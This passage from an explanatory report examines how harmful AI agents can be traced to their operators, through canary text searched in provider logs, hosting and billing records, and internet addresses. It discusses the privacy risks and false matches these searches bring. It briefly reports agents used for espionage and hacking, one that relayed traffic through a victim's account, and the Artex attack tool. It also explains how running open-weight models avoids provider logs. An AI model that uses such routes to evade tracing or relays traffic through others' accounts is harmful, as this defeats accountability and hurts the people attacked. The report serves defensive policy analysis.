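Under the proposal, a provider accepts requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason. It limits how many requests they can send, keeps a record for auditors and does not tell the operator about the search. Ordinary operators don't have to identify themselves to every website they visit, which is an advantage over permanent agent IDs.

But a canary can identify the account behind any agent that read the page, including agents that did no harm. A government could put one in an article by an exiled journalist and ask providers which accounts' agents had read it. The rule about legitimate reasons protects people only if an independent party enforces it. A provider could require evidence of damage, such as the shop's server log, before it searches its logs, and a court order before it discloses a name.

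A false match can badly hurt an innocent customer. If the provider suspends its account, the customer's products that depend on the model stop working, and the police may suspect the company's owner of a crime. Chocron and colleagues want staff to review each match before anyone acts on it, and want the threshold to reflect the consequences of a mistake. A provider could reasonably email every firm on a short list to ask whether its agent had been reading the lens shop's pages, but it would need much stronger evidence to suspend one of them.

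Even a correct match may lead to the wrong person. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reports that attackers now combine hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If the access came from a reseller, the account belongs to the reseller or to someone whose key the reseller stole. Legitimate companies also pass their customers' requests to models, and the search then has to continue in those companies' records.

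This search works only if the provider still has the text. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep logs for a limited time but do not specify how long. If a provider deleted its logs after 30 days, a complaint in the sixth week would come too late. If a customer's contract forbade the provider to store its text, there would be nothing to search. Longer storage would help victims, but it would also expose everyone's conversations to hackers and governments for longer. A better compromise would be for the provider to save the few relevant minutes of logs as soon as a request arrives and delete everything else on schedule.

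### Agents that use no model provider

The method does not work if the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because no outside company receives the text. It can still work if the operator pays another company to run the model, since that company has customer accounts and may keep logs.

Chocron and colleagues expect most capable agents to depend on a model provider, because operators want the strongest models and don't want to buy the hardware. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets. The group was well resourced but still willing to leave records with an American company.

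They may not need to for much longer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider in hacking. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch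 AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

An operator who wants to stay out of providers' logs must therefore use a model a few months behind the best closed ones. That lag matters to someone attacking a well-defended network, especially after a sudden improvement in closed models such as the one AISI observed in April, but much less to someone who wants to harass a programmer. The price-alert firm could leave its provider just to save money, because reading a price from a web page is easy for a model.

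Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) describes the model as too large for practically any single consumer machine. The compressed version would fill 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller models need far less. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the gap in practical use may be longer.

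It is much harder to tell how many agents run this way. Some indirect evidence comes from Artex, a free hacking tool released in August 2026 that can turn any language model into an agent for breaking into computers. Its developer removed it from GitHub, but the FBI says that copies and a commercial version still circulate (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). *FBI ARTEX Alert* (Todd) reports that researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. We can tell from this count that such agents are common, but not how many leave no trace with a provider, because Artex works with both hosted and private models.

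### What hosting companies know

An operator who runs a model privately may still rent the computer it runs on. The hosting company then has a customer account and payment records. It can match a network address and a time to a customer without reading any of the agent's text.

For the lens shop, tracing the address is more direct than using a canary. The shop's log already contains an address that belongs to a cloud company, which could look up who was renting the computer at that address at 14:03 on Saturday. The lookup would not depend on which model PriceHelper used or whether the model's provider kept logs, and nobody would have to review 150 false matches. Even if the cloud company would not name its customer, it could forward the complaint to that customer or shut down the machine.

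Canaries are more useful when the victim has no address for the agent or has a misleading one. Someone who receives a scam phone call sees only a telephone number, and an agent can relay its traffic through another victim's account, as OpenAI's agents did.

A hosting company's records are also only as reliable as its checks on customers. A criminal can pay with a stolen card or rent from a reseller that doesn't verify identities. Still, these records can outlast the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the rented server, but the company that owned it may have kept its billing records. To use them, an investigator would first have needed GitHub to disclose the IP address from which the agent connected.

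Hosting companies could check customers more carefully when they rent out enough chips to run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Few individuals need that much computing power, so the checks would inconvenience few of them. The checks would not cover an agent that runs on a gaming graphics card in somebody's home. In that case, the victim's log might show a home internet address, and the internet provider could identify the household that pays for the connection, but not who in it started the agent.
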